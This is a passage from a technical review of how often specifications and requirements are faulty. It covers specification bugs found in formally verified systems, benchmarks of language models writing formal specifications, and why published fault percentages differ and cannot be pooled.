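Another method is to mutate the specification instead of the program, making the specification slightly stricter. If the existing proof still succeeds, the program does something that the original specification did not require, and a person then decides whether it should have been required. This method produces fewer mutants, because specifications are shorter than programs, but it can miss faults. In the example with two arrays, Dafny needs an extra line of proof to accept the two-way arrow. A tool that tried the stricter specification with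 only the old proof would fail to verify the program and would probably discard the mutant.

### Ten bugs in six verified systems

Goldweber and colleagues combined mutation of specifications with two other methods. The first automatically checks for specifications that ignore the input or leave part of the output unconstrained. In the second, a tester writes small proofs about particular values. For the faulty sorting specification that an empty list satisfies, a tester might try to prove that [42, 500] is not an acceptable result for the input [42, 1, 500]. That proof fails, and a proof that the result is acceptable succeeds, which exposes the missing condition.

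They applied these methods to six open-source verified systems written in Dafny and found ten specification bugs. All six systems had at least one, and the developers confirmed all ten.

| System | Bugs | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| TrueSat, a solver for logic problems | 2 | One specification let the program ignore its input, and another left part of the output unconstrained |
| Eth2.0, a specification for the Ethereum blockchain | 1 | Part of the output was unconstrained |
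| AWS Encryption SDK | 2 | Encryption and decryption could each return a single zero byte for any input |
| QBFT, a protocol for agreeing on blockchain entries | 3 | Two bugs misdescribed what an attacker can do, and one left a function too free |
| DVT, which lets several computers do one Ethereum validator's job | 1 | The limits on what an attacker can sign were too loose |
| daisy-nfsd, a file server | 1 | Two operations could always return an error |

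(The study also covers eight small specifications with deliberately planted bugs, which say nothing about how common real ones are.)

Two of the QBFT bugs had partly cancelled each other out. In this protocol, computers approve an entry by signing it. The proof wrongly assumed that an attacker could not copy signatures out of certain messages. It also allowed the attacker to use honest computers' signatures without having received them, which should be impossible. When Goldweber and colleagues corrected only the first assumption, the proof failed, and they found a sequence of events that broke the protocol's main guarantee. The sequence depends on the second mistake, so it isn't a practical attack. But the original proof had succeeded only because the first mistake prevented the attacker from exploiting the second.

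The search took much less work than the eight months Fonseca's team spent. Once the automatic check had flagged a suspicious method, four bugs took less than an hour each to confirm, and the file-server bug took one or two hours. QBFT and DVT took up to several days of writing small proofs. The searchers had no special expertise in these systems, so the developers had probably never tested their specifications this way.

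All six systems had at least one specification bug, but they were not a random sample of verified systems. If they had been, the 95% confidence interval for the share with such a bug would be 54% to 100%. The result is weak evidence about the share of individual specifications that are faulty, since each system has many. It is also weak evidence of harm, because the code itself appeared correct for the five bugs that the automatic check led to. The encryption software did not actually return a zero byte, but the proof would not have stopped a later version from doing so. The file server's developers already knew about their bug.

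### Weak specifications in small Dafny programs

Amaral and colleagues used a larger sample of 794 Dafny files, mostly from a public benchmark, with some from AWS and from a project on Ethereum. Their tool made 118,458 mutants, of which 30,459 (26%) survived. This does not mean that 26% of the specifications were weak, since one weak specification can let through dozens of mutants and many survivors behave exactly like the original.

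The researchers spent eight hours manually examining 284 survivors from 24 randomly chosen files. Of these, 77 pointed to weak specifications, 157 were equivalent to the original program and 50 were unclear. The 77 came from five specifications, each in a different file. One specification, for inserting a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid tree but did not require it to contain the new value, so a program that inserted nothing would pass.

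Five of the 24 files were faulty (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 42%), though none of the five put users at risk. This is a rare prevalence estimate from a random sample, but the population is mostly small programs, and a language model had written four of the five faulty ones. The true figure for the 24 files could be higher, because the unclear survivors may point to more faulty files and mutation can miss faults.

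Silva and colleagues wanted firmer evidence than a surviving mutant. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. To show that a specification is weak, their tool DafnyCert looks for a second program that also passes verification and an input on which the two programs give different outputs. Anyone can rerun both programs to confirm the result.

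One example is a program that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its specification requires only that the answer is not negative. With a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462. A mutant that always returns 0 also passes verification, although the climber could not reach the rung.

In November 2026, Silva and colleagues reported evidence of this kind for 3,910 methods (named pieces of a program) from two benchmarks. They showed that 3,323 of the specifications (85%) were weak and 587 were strong. The 85% doesn't indicate how common weak specifications are in ordinary practice, because most of the methods came from a benchmark whose makers had asked a language model to write a weak specification and a strong one for each problem.

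The smaller benchmark is more informative because human reviewers had judged each of its specifications against a description of the task. DafnyCert's results imply that they had accepted 185 specifications as strong. Of those, 19 (10%) were weak. The programs were short exercises, so the gaps the reviewers missed should have been easier to see than in a large system.

A specification that is weak in this sense may still be correct. If a number occurs twice in a list, for example, a search program may be free to return either position, and the specification can allow both. A strong specification can also be wrong, since the one output it allows may not be the one wanted. Silva and colleagues found a specification in the smaller benchmark that completely determined the program's behaviour but did not match the description of the task.

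DafnyCert's automatic search, which relies on mutation, found evidence against 3,055 of the 3,323 weak specifications and missed the other 268 (8%). In 21 of the 268, Dafny had rejected every mutant, so mutation testing gave no sign that the specification was weak. The miss rate could well be higher for large systems because their inputs are more complicated.

### The audit of the Vero benchmark

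Mutation testing mostly looks for specifications that are too weak. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) includes a check for the opposite fault. It is a benchmark, published in August 2026, that tests whether AI agents can write verified software. It has 2,705 specifications in 43 code repositories, and Ye, Lou and colleagues reviewed the specifications by hand.

An impossible specification would make a capable agent look incompetent. The benchmark therefore lets an agent submit a proof that no program could meet a specification, that several specifications contradict each other, or that the supplied program does not meet its specifications. People then review what the agents flag. During the benchmark's construction, this audit found several errors that manual review had missed, in both specifications and programs.

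Ye and colleagues count errors here, not faulty specifications, but even 27 faulty specifications would be only 1% of the 2,705. That is well below one in ten, but the audit could not have found most of the faults described so far. An agent has no reason to report a specification that is too easy to satisfy, and it cannot prove such a specification impossible. The audit also finds an error only if an agent runs into it and proves it. These errors affected only the scoring of AI systems, so they did not put users at risk.

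### Searches that find nothing

Searches that find no specification faults are rarely published, because researchers presenting a new tool need examples of it working. A team that spends a week on a verified file server without finding anything will usually try another system. If ten teams each examine one system and only the four that find faults publish, readers will see faults in four out of four systems, although the true proportion is 40%. IronSpec's six out of six could be free of this problem, but readers can't tell how many other systems people have tried.

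Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing a sample before looking and reporting all of it. Amaral and colleagues did this with their 24 files, so their result includes the 19 in which they found no weak specification. Silva and colleagues reported on every method that met their entry conditions, strong or weak. Both samples consist mainly of small programs where a fault would hurt nobody. The evidence on software that people depend on, such as CompCert and Amazon's library, comes from individual systems that somebody had a particular reason to examine.

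## Error rates of specifications written by language models

Recent studies of language models have a known number of specifications and an agreed statement of what each should have said. Most of the counts of engineers' requirements and specifications so far lack one or the other. In the language model studies, researchers give a model a written description of a task, ask it for a formal specification, and compare the result with behaviour they already know to be right or wrong. Dividing the number of wrong specifications by the total written gives an error rate per specification. The researchers also choose the tasks before they know which specifications will fail, which avoids the bias in collections of accidents.

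### Contest problems with known answers

For *Verus-SpecGym* (May 2026), Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues gave six models 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. The models wrote specifications for Verus, a tool that proves properties of programs written in Rust. Each specification had a precondition, which defines the inputs a program must handle, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs for each input.

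An average problem came with 234 tests of four kinds:

- valid inputs, which the precondition should accept
- invalid inputs, which it should reject
- correct outputs, which the postcondition should accept
- wrong outputs, which it should reject

Many of the tests that a specification should reject came from contestants. After a program passes the site's official tests, another contestant can propose an input designed to break it. If the program gives a wrong answer on that input, the answer is a realistic mistake that a specification should reject.

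Verus normally analyzes a specification without running it. For each test example, the evaluator first used Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects the example. If Verus could prove neither, the evaluator converted the specification into ordinary code and ran it to see whether it accepted the example.

The success rate is the share of problems for which a model's specification gave the right answer on every test. The models had up to $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. They could see three sample tests, all examples that a specification should accept.

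| Model | Right on every test | Right on every test it should accept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The failures include specifications that did not compile, which nobody could have used in a proof. GPT-5.3-Codex failed on 245 problems, 54 of them because its specification did not compile. Of the 527 that did compile, 191 (36%) were wrong, which is a better estimate of its error rate than 42%. Many of the last three models' failures were also syntax errors, so their scores are a weaker measure of whether they understood the problems.

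GPT-5.3-Codex could often solve problems that it specified wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues had its Python solutions to 187 of these problems, and 153 of those solutions (82%) were correct. Which problems it succeeded on also depended partly on chance. It succeeded on 56% to 58% of the problems in each of three runs, but on only 35% in all three and on 76% in at least one.

### The pair (3, 6)

One of the problems asks for a program that splits a range of whole numbers into pairs, so that the two numbers in each pair have no common factor above 1. For the numbers from 3 to 6, the pairs (3, 4) and (5, 6) would do. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition that required, for each pair (*a*, *b*):

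$$a \bmod 2 \neq 0 \;\vee\; b \bmod 2 \neq 0$$

The specification required only that *a* and *b* not both be even. The problem statement explicitly requires their greatest common divisor to be 1, so this was purely an error in formalising a clear intention. Two of the tests contained the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6), and the specification accepted (3, 6) because 3 is odd, although 3 divides both numbers.

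In another problem, the program must choose four sticks that form the rectangle with the smallest ratio of squared perimeter to area. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required a rectangle but not the smallest ratio, so it allowed rectangles with larger ratios. On a third problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a complicated postcondition that rejected correct answers.

For preconditions, by contrast, allowing too many inputs is safer than allowing too few. If a precondition admits inputs that can never occur, the program has to handle them unnecessarily, and a proof about a good program may fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex both made this mistake on a problem about rectangles, when they left out a guarantee that a correct solution relies on. This is a nuisance but does not create false confidence. A precondition that excludes inputs that do occur is more dangerous, because the proof does not cover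 them. The overall error rate counts both kinds of error, so it overstates how often a specification would let a bad program through.

### When the program is already wrong

The Verus-SpecGym models never saw a program, but in practice people often want a specification for existing code that may contain a mistake. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) used 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 contest problems; 903 of the programs gave wrong answers. Three models received each problem with one of its programs, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification for it. The proof tool Frama-C then tried to prove that the program met the specification. If the program is wrong and the specification is faithful, the proof should fail.

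Suppose a program is meant to return the largest number in a list but starts its search from 0. For the list −3, −5, it wrongly returns 0. A specification could wrongly accept this program in two ways. It could be too weak, requiring only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list. Or it could copy the program's fault, requiring the result to be the largest of 0 and the numbers in the list.

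The table shows how often Frama-C proved one of the 903 wrong programs correct.

| Model | Specifications with valid syntax | Wrong programs proved | Specification copied the fault | Specification too weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 490 | 83 | 48 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 513 | 69 | 36 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 727 | 33 | 27 | 6 |

Of the 2,709 attempts, 185 ended with a proof of a wrong program, which is 7% of all attempts and 11% of those with valid syntax. Wang, Chen and colleagues judged that the model had followed the program instead of the requirement in 111 of the 185 (60%).

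The 7% is low partly because Frama-C failed to prove most programs, whether correct or wrong. With the same instructions, it proved only 15% to 25% of the 500 correct programs, depending on the model. Its success rate was highest on the simplest programs, which have no branches or loops, but it also proved a far larger share of the wrong programs in that group. Of the 72 wrong programs without branches or loops, it proved 29 (40%) against GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, 22 (31%) against DeepSeek-V4-Pro's and nine (13%) against GPT-5.5's. Better proof tools could therefore increase the number of wrong programs that pass, unless the specifications improve too.

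The division between copied faults and weak specifications is less certain than the total, because it comes from an automatic test whose labels agreed only moderately with human ones (kappa between 0.51 and 0.57). The test's published rule is also puzzling, because it counts accepting the program's wrong outputs as a sign of weakness, yet a specification that copied a fault exactly would accept all of them. But when people read a sample of 150 specifications, they labelled 48 as copying the fault and 27 as too weak, so copying does seem to be the more common problem.

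The models ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have worsened their results. GPT-5.5 did much better with HoarePrompt, a method in which it assessed the programs step by step in ordinary English. On a subset of 557 programs, it accepted 88% of the correct ones and only 6% of the wrong ones. It usually interpreted the requirement correctly but had trouble expressing it in a form that Frama-C could prove.

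Wang, Chen and colleagues tried to reduce these errors by having models work out the specification before looking at the code, but the total number of faithful specifications for wrong programs barely changed, rising from 676 to 680. Adding rounds of repair raised the total to 799, or 29% of attempts, although GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with the repairs than without them.

A specification copied from the code is likely to be wrong in the same place as the code, so copying removes the double protection that IronFleet had.

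### Specifications that pass with correct programs

Specifications of correct programs can be faulty too. For *VerusEval* (October 2026), Wang, Jiang and colleagues examined 7,081 specifications that Verus had accepted. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, had written them for existing functions. Each function also had a reference specification, which served as the statement of what people intended. A specification had to pass three checks:

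1. It must not be trivial, with a precondition that no input can meet or a postcondition that every output meets.
2. It must give the right answer on a set of correct outputs, wrong outputs and invalid inputs.
3. Verus must be able to prove it equivalent to the reference.

Of the specifications, 42% passed all three checks. The second check caught 24%, usually with a concrete example of the mistake. Another 29% failed only the third check, but some of those may be correct, since Verus can fail to prove that two equivalent specifications are equivalent. The share with a real fault is therefore probably between a quarter and a half, if the reference specifications are right.

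One faulty specification, for a function that returns the shortest list in a collection, required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], a program could satisfy the specification by returning [9].

Wang, Jiang and colleagues also examined whether the specifications in the 3,765 failed comparisons were too weak or too strong. In 599 (16%), Verus could prove only that the specification required no more than the reference, so it may be too weak. In 1,599 (42%), Verus could prove only that the specification required at least as much as the reference, so it may be too strong. The rest showed signs of both or were unclear.

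But many of the specifications that seem too strong may be better than the references. For a function that finds the smallest number in an array, the reference did not require the result to be in the array, but all 11 accepted specifications did. After the researchers repaired the reference, ten of the 11 were equivalent to it. They reviewed 61 references that looked suspicious and found probable defects in 36, which is 5% of all 762. Nobody reviewed the other 701, and any defects in those could also distort the measured error rate.

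Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, found even more weakness in specifications of Java methods. They called a specification adequate if its postcondition accepted at least 75% of correct outputs and rejected at least 75% of altered ones. Of 14,934 specifications that had passed verification, 65% met the first threshold, 40% met the second and 36% met both. Six language models had written about 95% of the specifications, and two older tools had written the rest.

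Many of these failures were crude. Of the verified specifications, 23% had no postcondition, so the verifier had almost nothing to check. In a few others, the model had changed the program. Of the remaining specifications, 48% were adequate.

A single specification can also be both too weak and too restrictive. One method swaps uppercase and lowercase letters and leaves other characters unchanged. A model's specification for this method required only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so turning "a" into "Q" would pass. Its precondition also excluded characters such as "+", which the method handles correctly.

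The Spec-Harness threshold is a rough measure of adequacy, matching human judgements for 67 of 100 specifications. Spec-Harness also checks specifications against the behaviour of the existing method, so these scores measure how well a model describes code, which is easier to check than whether a specification captures the intended requirement.

Silva and colleagues looked at single-method files in one Dafny benchmark and found that 70% of the specifications labelled strong allowed more than one output for some input. This means the labels were wrong, but the specifications themselves were not necessarily wrong.

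### Newer models and extra checks

The October revision of Spec-Harness includes a much newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, run through OpenAI's Codex coding agent. On an easier set of 120 methods, 88% of its specifications passed verification, and 60% both passed and were adequate. On a harder set of 120, the figures were 74% and 25%. So about a third of its verified specifications were inadequate on the easier set, and about two-thirds on the harder one. When the agent could see its Spec-Harness scores while it worked, those shares fell to about 15% and 41%, measured on tests it had not seen.

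Another way to reduce errors is to have a model review the specifications. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications, and it approved 49 of the 191 wrong ones. Keeping only those it approved would have cut the share of wrong specifications from 36% to 14%, but it would also have discarded 26 good ones. Amster and Baker (2026), in *claimcheck*, propose a more independent review, in which one model translates the formal statement back into English without seeing the requirement, and a second model decides whether the translation and the requirement mean the same thing.

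*AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, November 2026) provides the best evidence on the errors that remain after such checks. In the study, models wrote specifications and programs for 3,037 problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming. Each part had to pass tests and be accepted by other models used as judges, with up to 18 rounds of repair. People then reviewed 300 of the finished problems in full and found errors in 21. An attempt to prove the programs correct exposed an error in one more, bringing the total to 22 of 300, or 7% (95% confidence interval about 5% to 11%).

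Nine of the 22 errors were misunderstandings of the problem that affected the specification, so at least 3% of the specifications were wrong. Some of the other errors may have been in the programs. Each problem had two versions of the postcondition, one for proofs and one for running tests, and a proof that the two agreed. In the nine cases, both versions contained the same misunderstanding, so the proof could not reveal it.

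Wang, Yuan and colleagues also trained their own model to write specifications. It produced an acceptable specification for 84% of the 300 problems within four attempts, more than any of the leading general-purpose models they tested. On a separate benchmark, Verina, it succeeded on 85% of problems at the first attempt. Both scores come from automatic checks, which probably missed a few errors of the kind that only the human reviewers noticed.

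### Transfer to safety-critical work

These rates don't transfer directly to the software in an aircraft or a pacemaker. The tasks are small, usually a single function or a short program, and models do worse on harder tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 90% of the easiest problems in Verus-SpecGym but only 50% of the hardest. But safety-critical projects spend far more than $2.50 and 75 minutes on a specification, and several people normally review it.

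The study closest to embedded software is probably *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (June 2026), by Fan, Tran and colleagues. It covers 303 C functions, many of which manage memory directly. The models preserved the intended behaviour in 92% of preconditions and postconditions, but only 31% of the functions passed verification. For some of the inputs, the researchers had already written the intended behaviour in VeriFast's formal language, so the 92% partly measures whether the models left it unchanged.

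Language models wrote these specifications, and people may make different mistakes. People might be less inclined to copy a fault from the code in front of them, but none of these studies gave people the same tasks. People do miss weak specifications, such as the 10% that reviewers wrongly accepted as strong in Silva's smaller benchmark.

The largest difference is that every task starts from an intention someone has already written down, often with worked examples. Wang, Chen and colleagues point out that contest problems are more detailed and less ambiguous than industrial requirements, and do not involve complicated assumptions about the environment. In Jackson's terms, the models translate something close to *S* from English into a formal language. They do not have to work out what *R* should be or whether *E* is true.

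A language model could have formalised the A320's thrust-reverser rule perfectly and scored full marks, but the reversers at Warsaw would still have deployed too late because the rule itself caused the delay.

The rates therefore estimate only the risk of a mistake in turning a clear statement into a formal one. For language models, this risk ranges from a few per cent after tests, repair and review by other models to a third or more without them. The statement itself may also be wrong, but these benchmarks cannot measure that because their makers treat the written problem as correct by definition. Researchers would need a separate record of what people turned out to need to measure such errors, and that record usually exists only after a system has been in use.

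## Why the percentages differ and cannot be pooled

The percentages so far range from 6% to 100%, mainly because people counted different things. The table compares the main ones, with exact binomial 95% intervals where a study gives a proportion.

| Study | Items counted | Out of | Stage | Who judged | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lutz, via Packt | Errors from misunderstood interface requirements or missing robustness requirements | 209 safety-related errors on two spacecraft | System testing | One researcher | 44% (37–51%) |
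| Lutz and Mikulski | New requirements and confusions about requirements | 463 rover anomaly reports | System testing | Two researchers | 17% (14–21%) |
| Lutz and Mikulski | New flight-software requirements | 189 critical anomalies | In flight | Two researchers | 6% (3–10%) |
| Lutz and Mikulski | The same new requirements | 44 anomalies that led to work on flight software | In flight | Two researchers | 25% (13–40%) |
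| Langenfeld and colleagues | Reports of requirements defects | About 2,000 requirements | Development | One rater for early reports, another for late ones | 29 reports per 100 requirements |
| HSE | Incidents due mainly to specification | 34 control-system incidents | Mostly in use | HSE | 44% (27–62%) |
| Prokop | Incidents that extra code could have averted | 55 software incidents | In use | Two NASA teams | 40% (27–54%) |
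| Fonseca and colleagues | Specification bugs | 16 bugs in three verified systems | After proof | Researchers, with developers' replies | 13% (2–38%) |
| Monniaux and Boulmé | Faults in CompCert's formal models | No total | After proof | Researchers | No share |
| Priya and colleagues | Specification faults | 169 unit proofs, some sharing code | After proof | Researchers | Six faults, no share |
| Goldweber and colleagues | Systems with a specification bug | 6 verified systems | After proof | Researchers, with developers' confirmation | 100% (54–100%) |
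| Amaral and colleagues | Files with a weak specification | 24 Dafny files | After proof | Researchers | 21% (7–42%) |
| Silva and colleagues | Weak specifications | 185 that reviewers had accepted as strong | After review | A tool | 10% (6–16%) |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Wrong specifications by GPT-5.3-Codex | 527 that compiled | Before any proof | Tests | 36% (32–41%) |
| Wang, Yuan and colleagues | Problems with an error in the specification or program | 300 finished problems | After tests and repair | Human reviewers and a proof attempt | 7% (5–11%) |

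The intervals show only how much a result might vary by chance between random samples of the same size from the same population. HSE and Prokop did not draw random samples, so the real uncertainty about their figures is larger, by an amount nobody can calculate.

The HSE and Prokop figures should not be pooled, even though both concern incidents and both are near 40%. Pooling them would give 37 of 89 incidents, or 42%, and narrow the interval from 35 percentage points for HSE alone to 21, but it would be unclear what the 42% measured. HSE's 15 incidents probably include machines that needed a second switch, and Prokop's 22 include a satellite launch that may have had a correct specification and incomplete code.

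### A share is not a probability

Suppose a project has *r* requirements faults and *c* coding faults. The share that comes from requirements is

$$s = \frac{r}{r+c}$$

With *r* = 2 and *c* = 8, the share is 20%. Now suppose the team verifies its code against the specification, which removes a fraction *v* of the coding faults and leaves the requirements as they were:

$$s' = \frac{r}{r+(1-v)c}$$

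If *v* is 95%, an average of 0.4 coding faults remain, and requirements faults make up 2/2.4, or 83%, of the total. The project still has two requirements faults, and its total has fallen from ten faults to 2.4, but someone who looked only at the percentage might think the requirements had got worse.

Rushby traced every aircraft incident caused by software to flawed requirements. One would expect a share that high in an industry that is very good at writing code to a specification, whether or not it is bad at requirements.

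A proof raises the share of faults that are in the specification by less when it covers less of the code. If it covers code that contains only four of the eight coding faults, it removes 3.8 of those four, and the specification share rises to just 32%. This is consistent with what Fonseca's team found. Only two of their 16 bugs were in specifications, but the proofs did not cover the connecting layer, where most of the bugs were.

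A careful project and a careless one can also have the same share of requirements faults. If one has two requirements faults and eight coding faults, and the other has 20 and 80, the share is 20% for both. But if each requirements fault has an independent 1% chance of causing a failure in service, the chance of at least one such failure is 2% for the first project and 18% for the second. A third project with four requirements faults and 36 coding faults would have a share of only 10%, despite having twice as many requirements faults as the first.

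To get from a share to a probability, one needs to know how many faults there are and how likely each is to matter.

### Which faults get into the count

Nobody counts every fault in a project. Test records contain the faults that tests exposed, while accident collections contain faults that survived testing and then did harm. If *w<sub>r</sub>* and *w<sub>c</sub>* are the chances that a requirements fault and a coding fault get into a particular count, the share in that count will be roughly

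$$\frac{r\,w_r}{r\,w_r + c\,w_c}$$

Take the project with two requirements faults and eight coding faults. Suppose testing exposes 90% of the coding faults but only half of the requirements faults, because engineers who write tests from a document can easily miss what it lacks. Suppose also that a surviving requirements fault is three times as likely as a surviving coding fault to cause an accident.

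| Count | Requirements | Coding | Share from requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faults | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Faults that testing exposes | 1 | 7.2 | 12% |
| Faults that survive testing | 1 | 0.8 | 56% |
| Surviving faults, weighted by their chance of causing an accident | 3 | 0.8 | 79% |

Four analysts could correctly report 12%, 20%, 56% and 79% for the same software. The rates in this example are invented. Real projects rarely know their rates, so nobody can convert Lutz's figures from system testing into figures comparable with HSE's.

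### One cause or several

Walia and Carver (2009), in *A systematic literature review to identify and classify software requirement errors*, distinguish errors in a person's thinking from the faults they produce and the failures users see. One error can produce several faults, and several faults can combine to cause one failure, so the total for the same events depends on which of the three an analyst counts.

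The Warsaw accident adds one to the requirements total if every contributing factor is counted, but nothing if each accident is assigned one primary cause, because the Main Commission blamed the crew's decisions. Counting every factor can also make the percentages add up to more than 100%.

The problems in even a short document are hard to count. *Software Requirements* (Bell and Thayer, 1976) describes a graduate class in which one team wrote a 48-page specification for a student job-matching system and another team designed the system from it. The designers filled in 20 problem reports, in which Bell and Thayer found 32 separate problems. The instructor, Barry Boehm, estimated that the true number was over 50, and he had recorded several times that many in his notes.

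### Hindsight

Bell and Thayer also cite error data from four large projects, in which missing logic was the most common type of error in testing, accounting for 8.0% to 17.8% of reported problems. They found it virtually impossible to tell afterwards how many of these errors more complete requirements would have prevented. An analyst therefore has to choose whether to count them as requirements errors, as Prokop had to with missing code. Counting all of them instead of none would raise the share of requirements errors by 8 to 18 percentage points, depending on the project.

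Hindsight probably pushes some counts up, because a missing requirement looks obvious once an accident has revealed it. But there is also a downward bias because, as Bell and Thayer observe, people often fail to recognise requirements problems or blame them on bad design. They add that by the time somebody discovers a deficiency, the information about how it arose has usually gone.

### How well analysts agree

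Researchers have measured how consistently people classify defects, but mostly on easier questions than what caused the defect. In *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications*, El Emam and Wieczorek (1998) studied two pairs of inspectors who sorted code defects into types such as documentation, interface and data. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.66 for one pair and 0.82 for the other, which the usual guidelines rate as good and excellent.

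However, these values cover only the defects that both inspectors in a pair found, 99 of 432 and 41 of 173, so more than three-quarters of the defects had no independent second classification. El Emam and Wieczorek simulated the missing classifications, assuming that each inspector would have classified the defects they missed much like the ones they found, and kappa almost never fell below 0.6.

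Agreement between raters varies widely in other studies. Shape of Code's *Classification of code updates* (2026) reanalyses a study in which two people sorted 215 changes to early versions of Linux by purpose, such as correcting a fault or improving the code. Their kappa was 0.8. In another dataset, five people sorted 962 defects from one project and 675 from another by impact, with "requirements" as one of up to 13 categories. They agreed much less, with a kappa of around 0.3 for both projects. Shape of Code suggests that these raters were outsiders who had only the text of each report to go on.

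People seem to agree more on how to classify defects when the categories are broader. In Vetrò, Zazworka and colleagues' *Using the ISO/IEC 9126 product quality model to classify defects* (2012), six people classified 78 defects in a web application by the aspect of quality affected, and agreed better on six broad categories than on 22 narrow ones. When El Emam and Wieczorek merged two categories that their inspectors had trouble telling apart, the lower kappa rose from 0.66 to 0.73. Sorting defects into just "requirements" and "everything else" might therefore be more reliable than using a long list of categories, although that boundary is hard to draw.

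None of these raters had to explain why a fault arose, a task the Bosch researchers abandoned because their analysts disagreed. Sometimes raters disagree only about what to call a problem. When Bell and Thayer reclassified the problems in the students' 20 reports, they found three cases where one requirement was inconsistent with another. The students had put none in that category because they called such problems ambiguous.

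Classification mistakes also bias the share. Suppose 20 of 100 faults come from requirements, and an analyst classifies each fault correctly 80% of the time. The analyst will put 16 of the 20 under requirements, but also 16 of the other 80, for a reported share of 32%. If the true share were 80%, the reported share would be 68%. Such errors pull shares towards the middle, which could partly explain why HSE's and Prokop's figures look so similar.

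If two such analysts worked independently on the faults with a true share of 20%, their kappa would be about 0.26. This is close to the five raters' kappa, though kappas for different numbers of categories are not strictly comparable.

### Where the 70% figure comes from

In 2012 the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published a framework for improving the reliability of software-intensive systems. According to the framework, 70% of faults enter during requirements and architectural design, a figure other writers have often repeated. The institute's sources include the 2002 report *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a 2004 textbook by Daniel Galin.

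The 70% appears in the NIST report in a table that NIST labels an "example", which illustrates how to calculate the cost of finding errors late. NIST names no project or survey as the source of the 70%. Developers find 3.5% of errors during requirements and architectural design in that example, but 15% in another example two pages later.

NIST then asked companies for their own figures. It interviewed ten developers of engineering design software, but most did not track where their errors came from, and almost all of those declined to guess. NIST's published distribution for this group comes from four interviews at three companies. A second distribution comes from makers of routers and switches, and NIST mentions speaking to three of them.

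The last three rows here are calculated from NIST's tables.

| | NIST's example | Design-software developers | Router and switch makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that began in requirements | 70% (with architecture) | 15.6% | 30.3% |
| Errors that began in coding | 20% | 81.5% | 57.8% |
| Errors found after release that began in requirements | 73% | 4% | 28% |
| Requirements errors that lasted until after release | 21% | 1% | 9% |
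| Coding errors that lasted until after release | 15% | 6% | 9% |

The two surveys do not refute the 70%. They cover a handful of companies, and their tables have a stage called "requirements" but don't mention architecture, so some developers may have put architectural mistakes under coding. But they are the only data NIST collected on where errors originate, and both give a figure less than half as large.

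They also do not support the common belief that requirements errors survive longer than coding errors. But this is weak evidence against it, because developers could not include requirements errors that nobody had noticed yet.

Galin's textbook may have better data behind it. O'Reilly's *The Effectiveness and Cost of a V&V Plan*, a chapter from one of Galin's later books, cites surveys by large developers such as IBM and TRW on where defects begin, and assumes that the pattern has not changed substantially. One early TRW figure is much lower than 70%. Bell and Thayer report that up to 12% of the errors found in the code of large systems came from requirements problems that nobody discovered until testing. But that figure leaves out architecture and everything that reviewers caught earlier, so it doesn't refute the 70% either.

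The 70% figure may be about right for some kinds of software, but it rests on an illustration from NIST and whatever evidence a textbook used. It is not specific to safety-critical systems. It also combines requirements mistakes with architectural ones, and a proof can expose an architectural mistake if that mistake makes the system fail to meet its specification.

### What the studies agree on

People have found requirements and specification faults at every stage where they have looked, including after review, testing and proof. The faults are not universal, at least in small programs, since no one found any in most of the files that Amaral's team examined or in most of Wang and Yuan's finished problems.

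Two large projects also had fairly similar rates of requirements problems. Besides the student exercise, Bell and Thayer studied a ballistic missile defence system whose specification had about 8,248 paragraphs of requirements and supporting text. Two major reviews found 972 problems, or about 12 per 100 paragraphs, compared with 29 reports per 100 requirements at Bosch. A two- or threefold difference is unsurprising, because a paragraph is not the same as a requirement and the Bosch count covers a whole development project instead of two reviews. In both projects, people found most of these problems by reading the documents, before the software went into use.

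The kind of mistake found also seems to depend on the stage. As at Bosch, "incorrect" was the largest category in both of the missile project's reviews and in the student exercise, at over 30% each time. Omissions were more prominent in Lutz's system tests and on the spacecraft in flight.

Most of the specification faults in verified software had done no known harm when researchers found them, usually because the code was better than its specification required.

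In the studies that counted requirements alongside other causes, requirements or specification accounted for at most a little over half of the faults or incidents, even under the broader definitions. This is compatible with Rushby's view that wrong requirements are the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, if the developers he had in mind remove nearly all their coding faults before the software goes into service.

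## Turning base rates into a probability that the proven property is wrong

People who approve safety-critical software have to act as if they knew the probability that a particular proven property is wrong, although none of the percentages so far is that probability. Regulators already set probability targets for whole systems. Rushby explains where the best-known target comes from. A fleet of 100 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about ten million hours. If each aircraft has 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and regulators expect no such failure in the life of the fleet, each type of failure can have a probability of only about one in a billion per flight hour.

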